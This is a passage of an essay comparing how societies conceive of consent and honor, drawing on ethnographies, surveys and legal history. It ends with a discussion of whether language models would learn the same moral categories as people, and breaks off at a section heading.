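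Eriksson's list of objections would not reveal every difference in moral categories either. One mourner might object to loud laughter at a funeral because it hurts the family and another because it dishonors the dead, but both would probably choose "inconsiderate".

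## Consent across cultures

The same surgical cut is treatment if the patient is willing and assault if she is unwilling. English speakers call this difference consent, and they apply the same word to medical research, sex, police searches and contracts. That range makes consent a good concept for testing whether people elsewhere divide up morality in the same way.

The claim that a society "has no concept of consent" could mean that its language has no word for it, that people there neither ask for agreement nor openly refuse, or that a person's agreement does not decide whether an act is wrong. Any of these can be true without the others. English speakers had the word for centuries while English judges held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. A couple who have lived together for years may rarely ask each other's permission in words, though each would stop at once if the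 other objected. A suitor may carefully ask for the agreement of the bride's father rather than the bride's.

### Asking at the homestead

Medical researchers must usually obtain informed consent from the people they study, meaning agreement given freely after hearing what will happen and what the risks are. Some African scholars think this rule assumes a Western idea of the individual. Akpa-Inyang and Chima (2021), in *South African traditional values and beliefs regarding informed consent*, interviewed 12 biomedical researchers at the University of KwaZulu-Natal. One had studied mothers and small children in the rural north of the province. She could not speak to a mother until the head of the homestead had agreed, and if the mother was a teenager, her own mother had to agree too. When she tried to talk to a mother in private, the whole family came to listen. Another described mature patients,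 some as old as 57, who wanted to go home and speak to their mothers before accepting treatment. A third thought the people he worked with would not understand autonomy because "they don't think as individuals".

That conclusion goes well beyond the examples. A man of 57 who wants to speak to his mother may want her advice, her blessing or her permission, and only the last would mean that he cannot decide for himself. All the interviewees worked at one university, and several had recommended one another. Akpa-Inyang and Chima interviewed no patients or villagers. One interviewee, a general practitioner, thought the autonomy worth defending in South Africa was the patient's independence from the doctor, because black South Africans had a long history of other people deciding for them. He had no objection to patients deciding with their families.

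For *Preferences for onward health data use in the electronic age*, LeFevre, Welte and colleagues (2023) interviewed 62 women at South African maternity clinics and 12 health workers. They found that both groups knew the idea of consent and understood it as "an agreement" or "giving permission". The English word was less familiar to the women than *imvume* in isiXhosa and isiZulu, *tetla* in Setswana and *tumellano* in Sesotho, and some confused it with "concerned". A researcher who asks about "consent" in English could therefore easily conclude that people lack the idea when they just don't know the word.

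These women lived in or near cities and averaged 11.5 years of schooling, so they may differ from the mothers in the homesteads. Having a word for permission also doesn't settle who may give it. Two people can agree only on their own behalf, but a chief or a father can give permission for somebody else.

### Permission added or permission instead

Appiah, Raviola and Weobong (2024), in *Balancing Ethics and Culture*, reviewed 35 articles about informed consent in African research and found that 27 of them described the individual model of consent as conflicting with local values. This majority is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers included only articles that set out to examine the model's cultural and practical difficulties, and 14 of the 35 were commentaries or literature reviews rather than new studies.

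Many of the articles recommend involving elders or families, but involvement can mean different things. The table shows whether a researcher could go ahead under each of three possible rules.

| Elder or family | Person asked | Only the person decides | Both must agree | Only the elder or family decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees | Refuses | No | No | **Yes** |
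| Refuses | Agrees | **Yes** | No | No |
| Refuses | Refuses | No | No | No |

When a person and their elders must both agree, the person can still refuse but can't take part against the elders' wishes. Someone else's consent replaces the individual's only when it can override their refusal.

Most of the evidence on what communities want favors requiring both community permission and individual consent. Appiah and colleagues describe a Kenyan study in which community members widely agreed that chiefs and elders could let researchers into the area, but that households and individuals should then decide for themselves. At a malaria research site in Mali, a formal meeting with community leaders changed the procedure so that both the community and the individual gave consent.

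*Decolonisation and Self-Regulation as Alternative Paths to Data Science Health Research Governance* (Maduka, Akintola and colleagues, 2025) takes a stronger view. It compares research rules and practices in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana, Uganda and South Africa, and concludes that communal approval matters most and that individual consent is still required largely to satisfy funders. Its examples mostly fit the weaker claim. Researchers in Kenya discussed studies of vulnerable children at public assemblies, but then asked each child's caregiver for consent in private. Uganda's national guidelines provide for community advisory boards, but also state that community involvement should not override a person's voluntary consent. Practice may differ from official rules, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how researchers obtain consent in rural places where leaders have the final word.

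A leader's approval can make it hard for anyone to refuse. Appiah and colleagues cite a study in Malawi where some village leaders used threats and local by-laws to make people take part in research. In Eswatini, participants thought it right to involve community leaders, but the researchers worried that the leaders' standing put pressure on everyone else. A community may therefore officially require permission from both the leader and the individual, but act as though only the leader's counts.

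Maduka and colleagues also describe the custom in parts of Nigeria by which husbands consented for their wives and fathers for their unmarried daughters. They ask whether a woman who willingly lets her husband decide has exercised her autonomy. She arguably has if she can take the decision back at any time, because his authority then depends on her agreement. Otherwise, he decides whether or not she is willing. The Nigerian studies that Appiah and colleagues review suggest that both situations exist. Women in a breast cancer study often told their husbands or asked their permission, but insisted that they could make up their own minds. In a study of Yoruba women, men said that they protected women by deciding for them, and the women said that this limited their autonomy. Like the Druze wives whom Wainryb interviewed, these women did not simply share the view of the men in charge.

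Consent practices can differ widely within a country. In Botswana, caregivers in the capital decided for themselves whether to join a study, while villagers wanted the researchers to ask the community leader first. An article on Burundi reports that 72% of women having emergency surgery asked for a relative, usually the husband, to be present and agree to the operation, compared with 5.5% of men. If Burundians saw all patients as family members first and individuals second, men should have asked for a relative about as often as women.

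### Visits, gifts and soft refusals

Sexual partners rarely ask for consent as formally as researchers do, so it is harder to tell what counts as asking. De Meyer, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *‘If her body responds then you know she wants it’*, studied 173 young people, nearly all aged 18 to 26, in Guayaquil, Ecuador, and in informal settlements of Kampala, Uganda. "Sexual consent" was a new idea to most of them, and one young woman in Kampala had first heard of it that day. But they most often defined it as agreeing to have sex or respecting each other's limits. Others thought that a girl who did not resist had agreed.

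Few participants asked for agreement outright, which they found embarrassing. In Kampala, some young men took it as consent if a woman accepted gifts or visited them at home, and in Guayaquil an invitation to watch Netflix had much the same meaning. Women could also refuse without saying so. In Kampala they might bring friends along, keep the visit short or stop answering the phone.

Treating these signals as consent put women at risk. One Ugandan participant said that if a man raped a woman who visited him, people would ask what she had been doing there, but objected that a visit need not have anything to do with sex. A young woman in Ecuador had told her boyfriend clearly that she did not want to have sex, and he forced her anyway. Some participants also thought that a man who gave a woman money or presents was entitled to sex. People in the same neighborhoods thus understood that a woman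 could be unwilling, but disagreed about how much that mattered if she had accepted a gift or visited the man.

About 80% of the participants came from programs run by Plan International, the development charity that commissioned the study. They had probably heard more about consent than their neighbors, so it is more significant that the term was new to them. But the researchers translated the Luganda recordings directly into English, so the study is not good evidence about which Luganda words people use for agreement.

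In *I Wouldn't Believe Her at First*, Oware, De Angeles and colleagues (2023) found similar habits in Nairobi, where they held focus groups with 89 people aged 15 to 21 and interviewed 21 people individually. Participants said that a "soft no", said by a woman quietly or with a smile, could mean yes, while a "hard no", which was loud and firm and perhaps came with a frown, meant no. Women explained that anyone who said yes at once might seem "cheap", though some insisted that their own refusals always meant what they said.

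The young men agreed that they should respect a refusal, and one thought it would still be rape if he insisted until the girl gave in. But another said he would ask three more times to make sure, and a third would not believe a girl's first refusal. Everyone in the study had attended a school course on preventing sexual assault, which taught girls to refuse firmly and boys to seek consent. The interviewers also asked the focus groups to discuss the statement that a girl who says no means yes, which may have led people to talk more about double meanings.

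Young people in rich countries behave in much the same way. De Meyer and colleagues cite a review of studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, where young people valued clear verbal consent but found it awkward and unnatural. They usually showed agreement without words or by not resisting. They seem to differ from the participants in Kampala and Guayaquil mainly in knowing the official term.

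Americans have also had trouble matching the official terms to their own experience. *Rape and Sexual Coercion* (Sanday 2015) describes a 1985 survey of 6,159 American students by the psychologist Mary Koss. One in four of the women reported something that most states would have counted as rape or attempted rape. Most of the women whose experience met the legal definition of rape did not call it that, but the great majority thought of it in very negative terms and felt victimized. Of the men who had used force, 88% said it was definitely not rape. An anthropologist who relied on the women's use of the word might have concluded that they saw no wrong in what had happened to them.

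### Two peoples of Borneo

Some anthropologists have claimed that whole societies have no rape. In 1981, the American anthropologist Peggy Reeves Sanday compared ethnographies of 95 band and tribal societies. In *Rape-Prone Versus Rape-Free Campus Cultures*, she summarizes the result as 47% "rape free" and 18% "rape prone". Her more cautious 2015 summary describes the 47% as having a low frequency of rape, and gives the figures as shares of the societies with adequate information. These figures measure how often rape happens, or how often ethnographers heard of it, not how people think about it. A society could have very little rape because its members take refusals seriously.

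In *Individuation of the Drives of Sex and Aggression*, the anthropologist G. N. Appell describes the sexual vocabulary and customs of the Rungus of northern Borneo. In the section *Tabpa'an, Mangagai, and Mon Gizut*, he reports that most of his male informants denied that forced intercourse ever happened among them, and none of the women knew of a case. Under Rungus customary law, a woman could refuse and the man would stop. Men feared a fine from the village assembly, and Appell adds that a man seldom found a woman alone because people lived together in longhouses.

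But the Rungus had a fine of two gongs for forcing sex on a married woman. Appell found no case in which anyone had paid it, though a headman reasoned that there must have been cases, or people would not know the amount. Women also knew how to identify an attacker, for instance by marking his back with the lime that people chew with betel. The anthropologist Reed Wadley re-examined the evidence in *Rape in a “Rape-Free” Society* (1998) and concluded that it was equivocal and that the Rungus probably had rape, but infrequently.

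The Rungus word *miagai* describes an affair that both people pursue, while *mangagai* describes sex that the man brings about by seduction or persuasion. In Rungus stories, *mangagai* can also include tearing a woman's blouse while she struggles to escape. English speakers usually distinguish mainly between sex that a woman agreed to and sex that she did not, so they treat successful persuasion as permitted. The Rungus seem to have distinguished according to who started it, which groups persuasion with force. However, they did not use the words strictly. When Appell asked one headman for examples of *mangagai*, the headman described an affair that Appell knew had been mutual.

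In *It's only a penis* (2000), the Australian anthropologist Christine Helliwell made a bolder claim about the Gerai, a Dayak community in inland Borneo. She has since retold the incident behind it. One night, a man climbed through a widow's window and tried to get into her mosquito net while she slept, whispering to her to be quiet. She pushed him so hard that he got tangled in the net, and she shouted abuse at him as he fled. The old women of the longhouse found this very funny. Helliwell regarded it as attempted rape and asked the widow why she had not hit him, since he had been trying to hurt her. The widow answered, "How can a penis hurt anyone?"

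Helliwell concluded that rape was unthinkable among the Gerai. Links' *Making rape unthinkable*, which summarizes her argument, explains that the Gerai think of sex as meeting a need that both people have, so it does not occur to anyone that a man might force it on an unwilling woman. If that is right, they lacked a category for what most English speakers regard as one of the gravest wrongs.

The incident doesn't show that they lacked the idea of unwillingness. The widow was frightened and angry, drove the man out, and complained about him in public the same day. Nobody suggested that she should have let him stay. She denied only that he could have hurt her, which suggests that she saw the wrong as something other than an injury. This is hard to reconcile with theories that base all moral judgment on harm, though Schein and Gray would probably count her fear as harm. One failed attempt is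 also weak evidence of what a community would think of a successful one, and the old women might not have laughed if the man had been stronger.

### Whom the wrong is done to

People may agree that a man has done wrong but disagree about whom he has wronged. The Rungus made unmarried couples marry if they were caught having sex. In Appell's account of the terms, much depended on whether the woman had been willing.

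| | She had agreed to meet him | He had induced or forced her |
|---|---|---|
| Bride-price | Smaller | Full |
| The one item in it meant for her | She loses it | She receives it |
| Wedding | Shortened | Full |
| Extra payment to her father | None | A small piece of brassware |

The Rungus clearly distinguished willing women from unwilling ones, and an unwilling woman kept her good name. A woman's agreement did not make sex permissible, as it would for most English speakers today, and it left her worse off than if she had been unwilling. Compensation went to her father, or to her husband if she was married. A man who already had a wife also owed his own father-in-law a piece of brassware, even if he had only accosted another woman. If a woman's parents refused to accept an unmarried man who had induced her to have sex, he owed them a gong.

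Payment to a father does not prove that people thought only he had suffered, because the household may have been the unit that made and received payments. Rungus families also received the rest of the bride-price, which they used to pay for the sons' marriages or to buy rice in hard times. But the rules gave the woman no claim of her own.

Under the ancient laws in chapter 22 of Deuteronomy, a man who forces an unbetrothed virgin must pay her father fifty shekels of silver and marry her. The same chapter holds a betrothed woman blameless if a man attacks her in open country, because she may have cried out with nobody there to save her. These laws treat a woman's unwillingness as relevant to her guilt, but award the payment to her father.

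The seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale held that a wife consented to sex with her husband by marrying him and could never withdraw that consent. English courts abandoned this rule only in 1991. In South Korea, the chapter of the *Criminal Act* that covers rape was headed "crimes concerning chastity" until 1995, when legislators renamed it after the acts themselves. A husband or family can claim an interest in a woman's chastity, and in many places their honor has depended on it. A legislator who thinks of rape as an offense against chastity will find it hard to see how a man could rape his own wife.

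In Shweder's scheme, these rules treat the act mainly as a violation of the ethic of community, while modern rape law treats it mainly as a violation of the ethic of autonomy. The change has happened recently and within individual societies. Sanday notes that even in the United States, rape laws applied mainly to force by a stranger until feminists campaigned to change them in the 1970s.

### Agreement obtained by a lie

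Philosophers commonly hold that a lie can invalidate consent just as a threat can, because people who are deceived have not agreed to what happens to them. Most Americans appear to disagree. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers tested more than two dozen scenarios about sex, surgery, medical research, police searches and contracts. Most participants thought that people who were tricked into agreeing had still consented.

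These participants may have meant only that the person said yes without being threatened. They could believe that and still think the liar behaved very badly. If so, consent in the ordinary American sense rules out fewer complaints than consent in the philosophers' sense, since someone can consent and still have a serious complaint. American criminal law has mostly followed the ordinary concept for sex, so a man who lies about his job or his marriage to get a woman into bed has not usually committed rape.

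Sommers's result is a useful check on the studies from Africa and Latin America. The philosophers' concept of consent is a poor baseline for comparing cultures if most people in the philosophers' own countries don't share it. If researchers had found that most people in Kampala say a woman tricked into surgery consented to it, many readers would have taken this as evidence that Ugandans think about consent differently from Westerners. Nobody seems to have put the same scenarios to people in a wide range of societies, so it isn't known whether ideas of consent vary more between countries or within them. The gaps between city and village in Botswana and between men and women in Burundi suggest that the variation within a country can be just as large.

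### What recurs and what changes

The best candidate for a universal core is that people can be unwilling, that their unwillingness matters to them, and that those around them recognize it. The Gerai widow's neighbors understood why she was shouting. The Rungus asked whether a woman had been willing before they settled her bride-price, and young people in Kampala who had never heard of sexual consent could list the ways a woman shows that she isn't interested. This core does not imply that unwillingness makes an act wrong, or that it outweighs a husband's rights or a chief's orders. Ethnographers and interviewers, who brought the question of consent with them, may also have paid more attention to unwillingness than the people they studied did.

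Societies differ over what needs permission and who may give it, which can be the person, a parent, a husband or a chief, alone or together. Staff at the South African maternity clinics thought they should have a woman's consent for an examination or an HIV test, but not for later uses of her health records. Most of the women did not know that anyone used their records for anything except their care. Hale thought one agreement covered every occasion for the rest of a marriage, whereas the young man in Nairobi asked again after each refusal, as if a no lasted only until his next question.

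People also show agreement in different ways, so a method that makes it clear in one place can obscure it in another. Research ethics committees often require a signature as proof that a person has agreed freely. Appiah and colleagues cite research assistants in the Democratic Republic of Congo who said that participants disliked signing and feared that the form committed them to something unknown. In parts of Egypt, asking for a signature could suggest that the researcher did not trust the person. Many people in Ethiopia preferred to consent aloud because they associated signing with legal liability. They were willing to take part and wanted the researchers to ask them, but did not think a form was the right way to ask.

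## Honor across cultures

In many of the places where a father or husband could claim compensation for a sexual offense, people thought the offense had damaged his honor. English speakers also use "honor" for a soldier's courage, a student's refusal to cheat and a general's medals. Anthropologists and psychologists have applied the word to societies from Spain to Iran, but they disagree about whether people in these societies share one moral category or have different ones that English speakers call by the same word.

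### The deceived husband of Andalusia

Around 1950 the British anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers worked in a town of about 3,000 people in the mountains of southern Spain. His essay on honor there first appeared in 1965 in *Honour and Shame: The Values of Mediterranean Society*, edited by his colleague J. G. Peristiany. Pitt-Rivers defined honor as a person's worth in his own eyes and in the eyes of his society. His 1968 encyclopedia entry, *Honor*, explains how the two are connected. A man who thinks well of himself claims respect by the way he behaves, and other people grant or refuse it. If they refuse and he puts up with it, he loses his honor. He therefore has to be ready to defend his claim, and Pitt-Rivers thought that cowardice always destroys it.

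In the honor code Pitt-Rivers describes, deceiving another man brings no dishonor, but going back on a commitment does, because it looks like cowardice. Most English speakers would divide up these wrongs differently.

In *Honor and Social Status in Andalusia*, Pitt-Rivers (1977) reports that townspeople said an honorable person had *vergüenza*, roughly "shame", meaning that he or she cared what others thought. They expected both sexes to be honest and loyal. A woman also had to keep her sexual purity, and a man had to defend himself and his family, including the purity of his mother, wife and daughters. If a wife took a lover, people ridiculed her husband and said that he wore horns. The Church considered the lover a sinner, but he kept his honor.

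People who judged by Schein and Gray's template would blame the lover for what he did and pity the husband who suffered it. Pitt-Rivers reports that the townspeople instead held the husband responsible because he had failed to protect his family. They thought the lover had only followed his nature. Schein and Gray could say that the family was the victim and the husband had allowed the harm. But as with the Ilongot headhunters, only someone who already knew the local expectations could have worked that out.

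Even within the town, people differed over whom to call *cabrón*. Educated people used the word only for a deceived husband. Poorer people also used it for a man who left his wife for another woman, since he too had failed his family, and young men might gather outside his house with cow-horns, bells and obscene songs. A rich man who kept a mistress in a second household escaped the songs because he could afford to look after both families, and Pitt-Rivers thought he even gained in masculinity. In a later lecture, Pitt-Rivers (1997) stressed that the criteria of honor vary with social status as well as from country to country.

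### One English word for several local ones

In 1980 the anthropologist Michael Herzfeld attacked the idea that honor and shame were the shared values of the Mediterranean. Sacchi and Viazzo, in *Honour, History, and the History of Mediterranean Anthropology*, quote his description of the pair as a mere "summation of 'translated' terms". Ben-Yehoyada (2016), in *Mediterraneanist anthropology*, asks why anthropologists should translate the Italian *onore*, the Algerian *nif* and the Greek *egoismos* all as "honour". *Nif* literally means "nose", and *egoismos* is closer to self-assertion. A researcher who uses one English word for all three will naturally find that the three societies share a value. According to Albera (2006), in *Anthropology of the Mediterranean*, Herzfeld thought such generalizations came too early and hid the variety that fieldworkers had found.

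Herzfeld's objection shows only that nobody had established that the three words mean the same thing, not that their meanings differ. The psychologists Kollareth, Fernandez-Dols and Russell (2018) have since tested translations of this kind in *Shame as a Culture-Specific Emotion Concept*, comparing the English "shame" with its usual equivalents in Spanish (*vergüenza*) and in Malayalam, a language of southern India. They concluded that shame is not the universal concept that earlier research had assumed.

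People who use the same word may also disagree about it. In *Barren Ground*, Coombe (1990) criticizes John Campbell's classic study of the Sarakatsani, Greek shepherds whose families competed for honor. Campbell thought a reputation for honor was everyone's chief concern, but Coombe doubts this was true of a fifth daughter or a disgraced wife. Sarakatsan women told one another that they disliked sex, and they sympathized with a bride who said she would take a knife to her wedding and castrate her husband. Campbell took the women's talk and quarrels as support for the honor code. Coombe suggests the women may have been rejecting the men's belief that female desire is insatiable and needs controlling. She allows that both readings may be true, and Campbell's book doesn't give enough of the women's own views to settle the question.

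### A right to respect

From 1976 to 1982 the anthropologist Frank Stewart lived for long periods among Bedouin herders in the Sinai desert, studying their customary law. He readily translated their word *'ard* as "honor", but found that few of his colleagues had asked what honor is. He gives his own answer in *What Is Honor?* (2000).

Stewart imagines two German aristocrats of the late nineteenth century quarreling alone in a room. One calls the other a liar. Nobody else hears, so the second man's reputation is safe, and he is as honest and brave as before. Yet his code requires him to challenge the first man to a duel. Honor therefore cannot be the same as reputation or integrity. Stewart argues that it is a right to be respected as an equal. A man can have this right because of his rank or his honesty, for example, just as someone can have a right to $100 because of a sale or a loan.

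The kind of honor that interests him, which he calls personal honor, meets four conditions:

- A person can lose it.
- It is indivisible, so nobody can lose half of it.
- Keeping it requires following certain rules, the honor code.
- The language has a word or fixed phrase that regularly refers to it.

Stewart's best evidence that honor is a right comes from contracts. In late medieval Germany, a nobleman could borrow money with his honor as security. If he didn't repay, the lender could publish a letter denouncing him, often with a picture of him hanging upside down. A Bedouin can guarantee another man's promise by saying that it is "in my *'ard*". If the guarantor fails to make the promise good, the other party may raise a black flag near a well, and news of the guarantor's disgrace spreads. Stewart thinks the two customs developed independently. He argues that people can pledge a right,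 but hardly a feeling or other people's opinion of them.

Europeans and Bedouin thus both had personal honor as he defines it, but they had different rules about what threatened it.

| | Western Europe before the First World War | Bedouin of Sinai |
|---|---|---|
| A man insults or slaps another | Threatens the victim's honor | Gives him grounds for a lawsuit, but does not touch his honor |
| A man seduces a married woman | Offends mainly her husband's honor | Offends the honor of her father, brothers and other male-line kin |
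| How an offended man restores his honor | By violence, as in a duel | By winning an award from a special judge |
| Whether the word also covers high rank | Yes | No |

In principle, a Bedouin man could lose his honor only by failing in certain duties. He had to make good his guarantees, help a traveling companion under attack, manage a dead brother's property honestly until the sons grew up, and act if someone seduced his daughter. An English lawyer would put the first three under contract, rescue and trust property, and the last perhaps under no legal heading. The Bedouin grouped them together, and judges called *mansads* heard all disputes about honor and no others. This is unusually good evidence for an emic category because it comes from how people ran their courts rather than from their answers to a researcher.

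Stewart concludes that there is no single Mediterranean concept of honor. He thinks Spanish and Italian ideas were close to German and English ones and, more tentatively, that Arab ideas on the Mediterranean coast were close to those of Arabs elsewhere. His European evidence comes largely from the classes that fought duels, so some of the contrast between Europeans and Arabs may be between aristocrats and herders. The historians Peregrine Horden and Nicholas Purcell, writing in the same year, thought reports of honor from all around the sea strongly suggested a shared culture. Both conclusions could be correct, since Horden and Purcell allowed for a great deal of local variation and Stewart was comparing the rules of honor.

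Herzfeld's complaint applies less to Stewart, who distinguishes the Bedouins' ideas from his own. But Stewart's fourth condition is that the language must have a word for honor. In the University of Edinburgh's *F.H. Stewart, Honor (1994)*, a review of his earlier book, Linda Rocchi objects that a method so focused on words misses situations in which people act on honor without naming it. She thinks this is why Stewart believed that honor had collapsed in the modern West.

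### Bumping into southerners

Psychologists took up honor in the 1990s, when Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen tried to explain why white men in the American South were more likely than northerners to kill someone over an argument. They thought that where the law offered little protection, herders, whose wealth is easy to steal, needed a reputation for answering even small slights with violence. In their account, herders from the fringes of Britain settled much of the South, and their descendants kept this attitude after they stopped herding.

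In 1996 Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues tested this on white male students at the University of Michigan, some from the North and some from the South. As each student walked down a narrow hallway, a man secretly working for the researchers bumped into him and called him an "asshole". A control group was not bumped or insulted. Before and after, the researchers measured the students' saliva for cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which rises with competition and aggression.

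| | Southerners, insulted | Southerners, control | Northerners, insulted | Northerners, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In another of the experiments, a very large man then walked straight toward the student in a hallway too narrow for both of them. Northerners stepped aside when he was about six feet away, whether or not anyone had insulted them. Southerners who had not been insulted were more polite and stepped aside at about nine feet, but those who had been insulted waited until he was about three feet away.

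These were small groups of students who had left the South for a northern university, so the result may not hold for southerners in general. It also concerns how strongly men react to an insult, not how they classify it. A northerner might think the insult challenged his honor and still not care much.

The Sinai Bedouin are an awkward case for Nisbett and Cohen's explanation. They lived off camels and goats in a desert without police, so they should have been very sensitive to insults, yet their code of honor ignored insults. Nisbett and Cohen could answer that the Bedouin had effective courts of their own. If so, herding does not by itself make insults a matter of honor, and the explanation depends more on whether people can get justice without fighting.

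### Honor, face and dignity

Cohen and Angela Leung later developed a broader scheme that sorts societies by what they think gives a person worth. In a *dignity* culture, everyone has equal worth that other people can't take away, and good people follow their own standards. In a *face* culture, worth depends on meeting the obligations of one's position, so people value humility and harmony. In an *honor* culture, people must claim worth and get others to recognize it, and they can lose it to a rival. Psychologists usually assign North America and northwestern Europe to dignity, East Asia to face, and the Mediterranean, Latin America and the American South to honor. The Bedouin don't fit these labels neatly, since their most common word for honor is *wijh*, which means "face".

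In *Are Mediterranean societies "cultures of honor?"*, Vignoles, Kirchner-Häusler and colleagues (2024) tested whether the scheme correctly describes how people in these regions think. They surveyed 2,942 students in 11 societies and then 5,471 adults in 14. Participants rated statements, such as that people should not allow others to insult their family, first according to their own views and then as they thought most people in their society would. The researchers adjusted for differences in how people use rating scales.

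People in the Middle East and North Africa thought honor mattered more in their societies than people in the other regions did, followed by Greeks and Greek Cypriots. Spaniards and Italians gave answers much like those of the British and Americans. The students also said how bad most people in their society would feel about losing four things that the researchers regarded as parts of honor. In the table, zero is the average of the five regions.

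| Concern about losing | Britain and US | Spain and Italy | Greece and Cyprus | Türkiye, Lebanon and Egypt | Japan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family reputation | −0.46 | −0.31 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Family authority | −0.33 | −0.26 | 0.23 | 0.64 | −0.29 |
| Sexual propriety | −0.56 | −0.76 | −0.15 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Integrity | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

Authority over one's family distinguishes the eastern and southern Mediterranean most clearly. Concern for family reputation is also high there, but not reliably different from that of the Japanese and Koreans. Sexual propriety sets Türkiye, Lebanon and Egypt apart from Europe but not from East Asia. Integrity did not differ reliably between any of the regions. When the students answered for themselves, the East Asians were the most worried about family reputation and sexual propriety, as one would expect of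 honor cultures under the scheme.

The result for Spain is surprising given what Pitt-Rivers saw there. Spaniards may have changed since 1950, but the researchers found no clear sign in the survey of adults of a recent generational shift in Spain or Italy. They suggest that earlier studies made Spain look like an honor culture by comparing it with the Netherlands, where people care unusually little about honor. Stewart's view that Spanish and Italian ideas were close to English ones fits these results well.

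Men and women in the same society gave almost the same answers, although ethnographers describe quite different codes for each sex. Both can be true, since a brother and sister can agree that she must be chaste and that he must defend her. The one clear difference was that women rated their society's concern with sexual propriety higher than men did.

### *Qeirat*

The researchers in that survey chose in advance which parts of honor to ask about. Mohammad Atari and two colleagues asked people in Iran to describe moral values in their own words. From the answers they identified *qeirat*, a protective concern for one's kin, faith and country, as a distinct value that was not on the standard list of moral foundations.

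English speakers might use "possessive" for a man who watches over his sister's suitors, "patriotic" for one who volunteers to defend the border, and "devout" for one who won't tolerate insults to his religion. A Persian speaker can praise all three men for their *qeirat*, and saying that a man has none is a serious insult. Persian has other words for a good name (*aberu*) and for the women whose chastity a man must protect (*namus*). Translators often use "honor" for all three words, which is the problem Herzfeld raised.

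A proponent of moral foundations theory could describe *qeirat* as a mixture of loyalty, authority and purity, but that would not explain why people group protecting a sister with protecting the border. Atari and his colleagues studied only one country and grouped the answers themselves, so it would be useful to know whether other Iranians would sort the same acts the same way.

### Whether the parts predict the rules

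On one view, honor is a local combination of concerns that people have everywhere, such as reputation, loyalty and respect. Curry and his colleagues would expect this of honor, as they do of filial piety. The survey gives this view some support. Within societies, wanting to defend the family's reputation and wanting to show off power and retaliate formed separate factors, so a person can hold one strongly without the other. But people who differ over how strictly to apply two rules may still think of both as rules of honor.

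Alternatively, honor may have rules of its own that cannot be worked out from its parts. Europeans and Bedouin both cared about reputation, loyalty and respect, but a slap affected a man's honor only in Europe. Stewart dates personal honor in Western Europe from about the thirteenth century to the First World War. People presumably cared about their reputations before and after, which suggests that the parts alone do not produce honor. Rocchi's doubts about the collapse of honor weaken this historical argument, as does her point that honor already had a central place in the law and politics of fourth-century Athens.

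Proponents of the compound view can add facts about each society to the list of parts. A married Bedouin woman kept strong ties to her father's kin, which would explain why her seducer offended them rather than her husband. People without police depend heavily on guarantors, which would explain why a guarantor who failed lost his honor. These explanations are plausible, but Stewart already knew the rules when he wrote about the ties and the guarantors. In a real test, researchers would have to predict rules they did not already know.

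To test whether one society's idea of lost honor can be broken down into parts, researchers could write a hundred stories and ask local people whether the person in each had lost honor. Other local people would rate the same stories for disloyalty, disrespect, damage to reputation and any other parts on a list fixed beforehand. A statistical model would learn from eighty stories to predict the honor judgments from these ratings, and then predict the judgments for the other twenty. Suppose that two local people agree on about 90% of new stories. If the model also gets about 90% right, the listed parts are enough to predict the honor judgments. If it gets only 70% right, and local people agree about the stories it gets wrong, they are probably using a rule that the list leaves out.

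A poor result might mean only that the list was too short, so the researchers would need to try the same list in several societies without adding to it. A good result could also mislead, because people may rate an act as more disloyal if they think it made a man lose his honor. As a check, researchers could tell outsiders about a society's kinship, courts and livelihood but not its honor code, and ask them to predict the verdicts from the parts alone.

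Herzfeld's question needs a separate test. Speakers of Italian, Greek, Arabic and Persian could read the same stories and say whether *onore*, *egoismos*, *'ard* or *qeirat*, respectively, was at stake in each. If they chose mostly the same stories, "honor" would be a fair translation of all four words. If they did not, the surveys would still measure concern for family reputation and the other concerns they cover, but there would be little reason to add the scores together and call the total honor.

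## What each view implies a learning system would extract

To test whether honor breaks down into parts, researchers would have to list the parts themselves. A large language model starts without such a list. It learns by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, so it has to form whatever internal categories help it predict what people write, including what they write about right and wrong. Those categories might be evidence about how humans divide up morality if very different learners tend to form the same ones, but they are much weaker evidence if they depend mainly on how each system learned.

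### Why different learners might form the same categories

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposed in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that a short summary of most physical systems contains everything that matters to things far away from them. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but its angle is all anyone needs to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. Wentworth calls such summaries natural abstractions. He hypothesizes that many of the categories people use are natural abstractions, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones.

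Wentworth's examples of natural abstractions are mostly physical. One commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* found the idea more plausible for trees than for justice, because human ideas of justice probably depend on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. Another objected that cultures form different abstractions even though human brains are nearly identical. Wentworth replied that not every mind uses every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but anyone who does have it means the same thing by it. On this account, an English speaker might similarly lack the concept of *buxiao* but could learn it from a few examples. So even if moral categories are natural abstractions, societies may still use different ones.

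Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made part of the idea precise. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whatever his is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has one exactly when her variable meets two conditions:

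- *Mediation.* Once you know the variable, neither part of the world tells you anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy.* Either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both, at least approximately. You can measure it in any corner of the container, and once you know it, observing the molecules in one corner doesn't help you predict those in another.

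Honor among the Sinai Bedouin might come close to being a natural latent. If gossip is one part of the world and the courts are the other, both would probably reveal whether a man's honor was at stake, the courts through the fact that a *mansad* was hearing the case. Honor would then satisfy redundancy. Mediation is more doubtful, because serious cases probably cause more gossip and also lead to larger awards. Someone who knew only that honor was at stake could still use the gossip to predict the award, so honor would fail the test by itself, although honor and seriousness together might pass. Many moral concepts may fail outright, since Wentworth and Lorell note that a natural latent does not always exist.

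### What neural networks have in common

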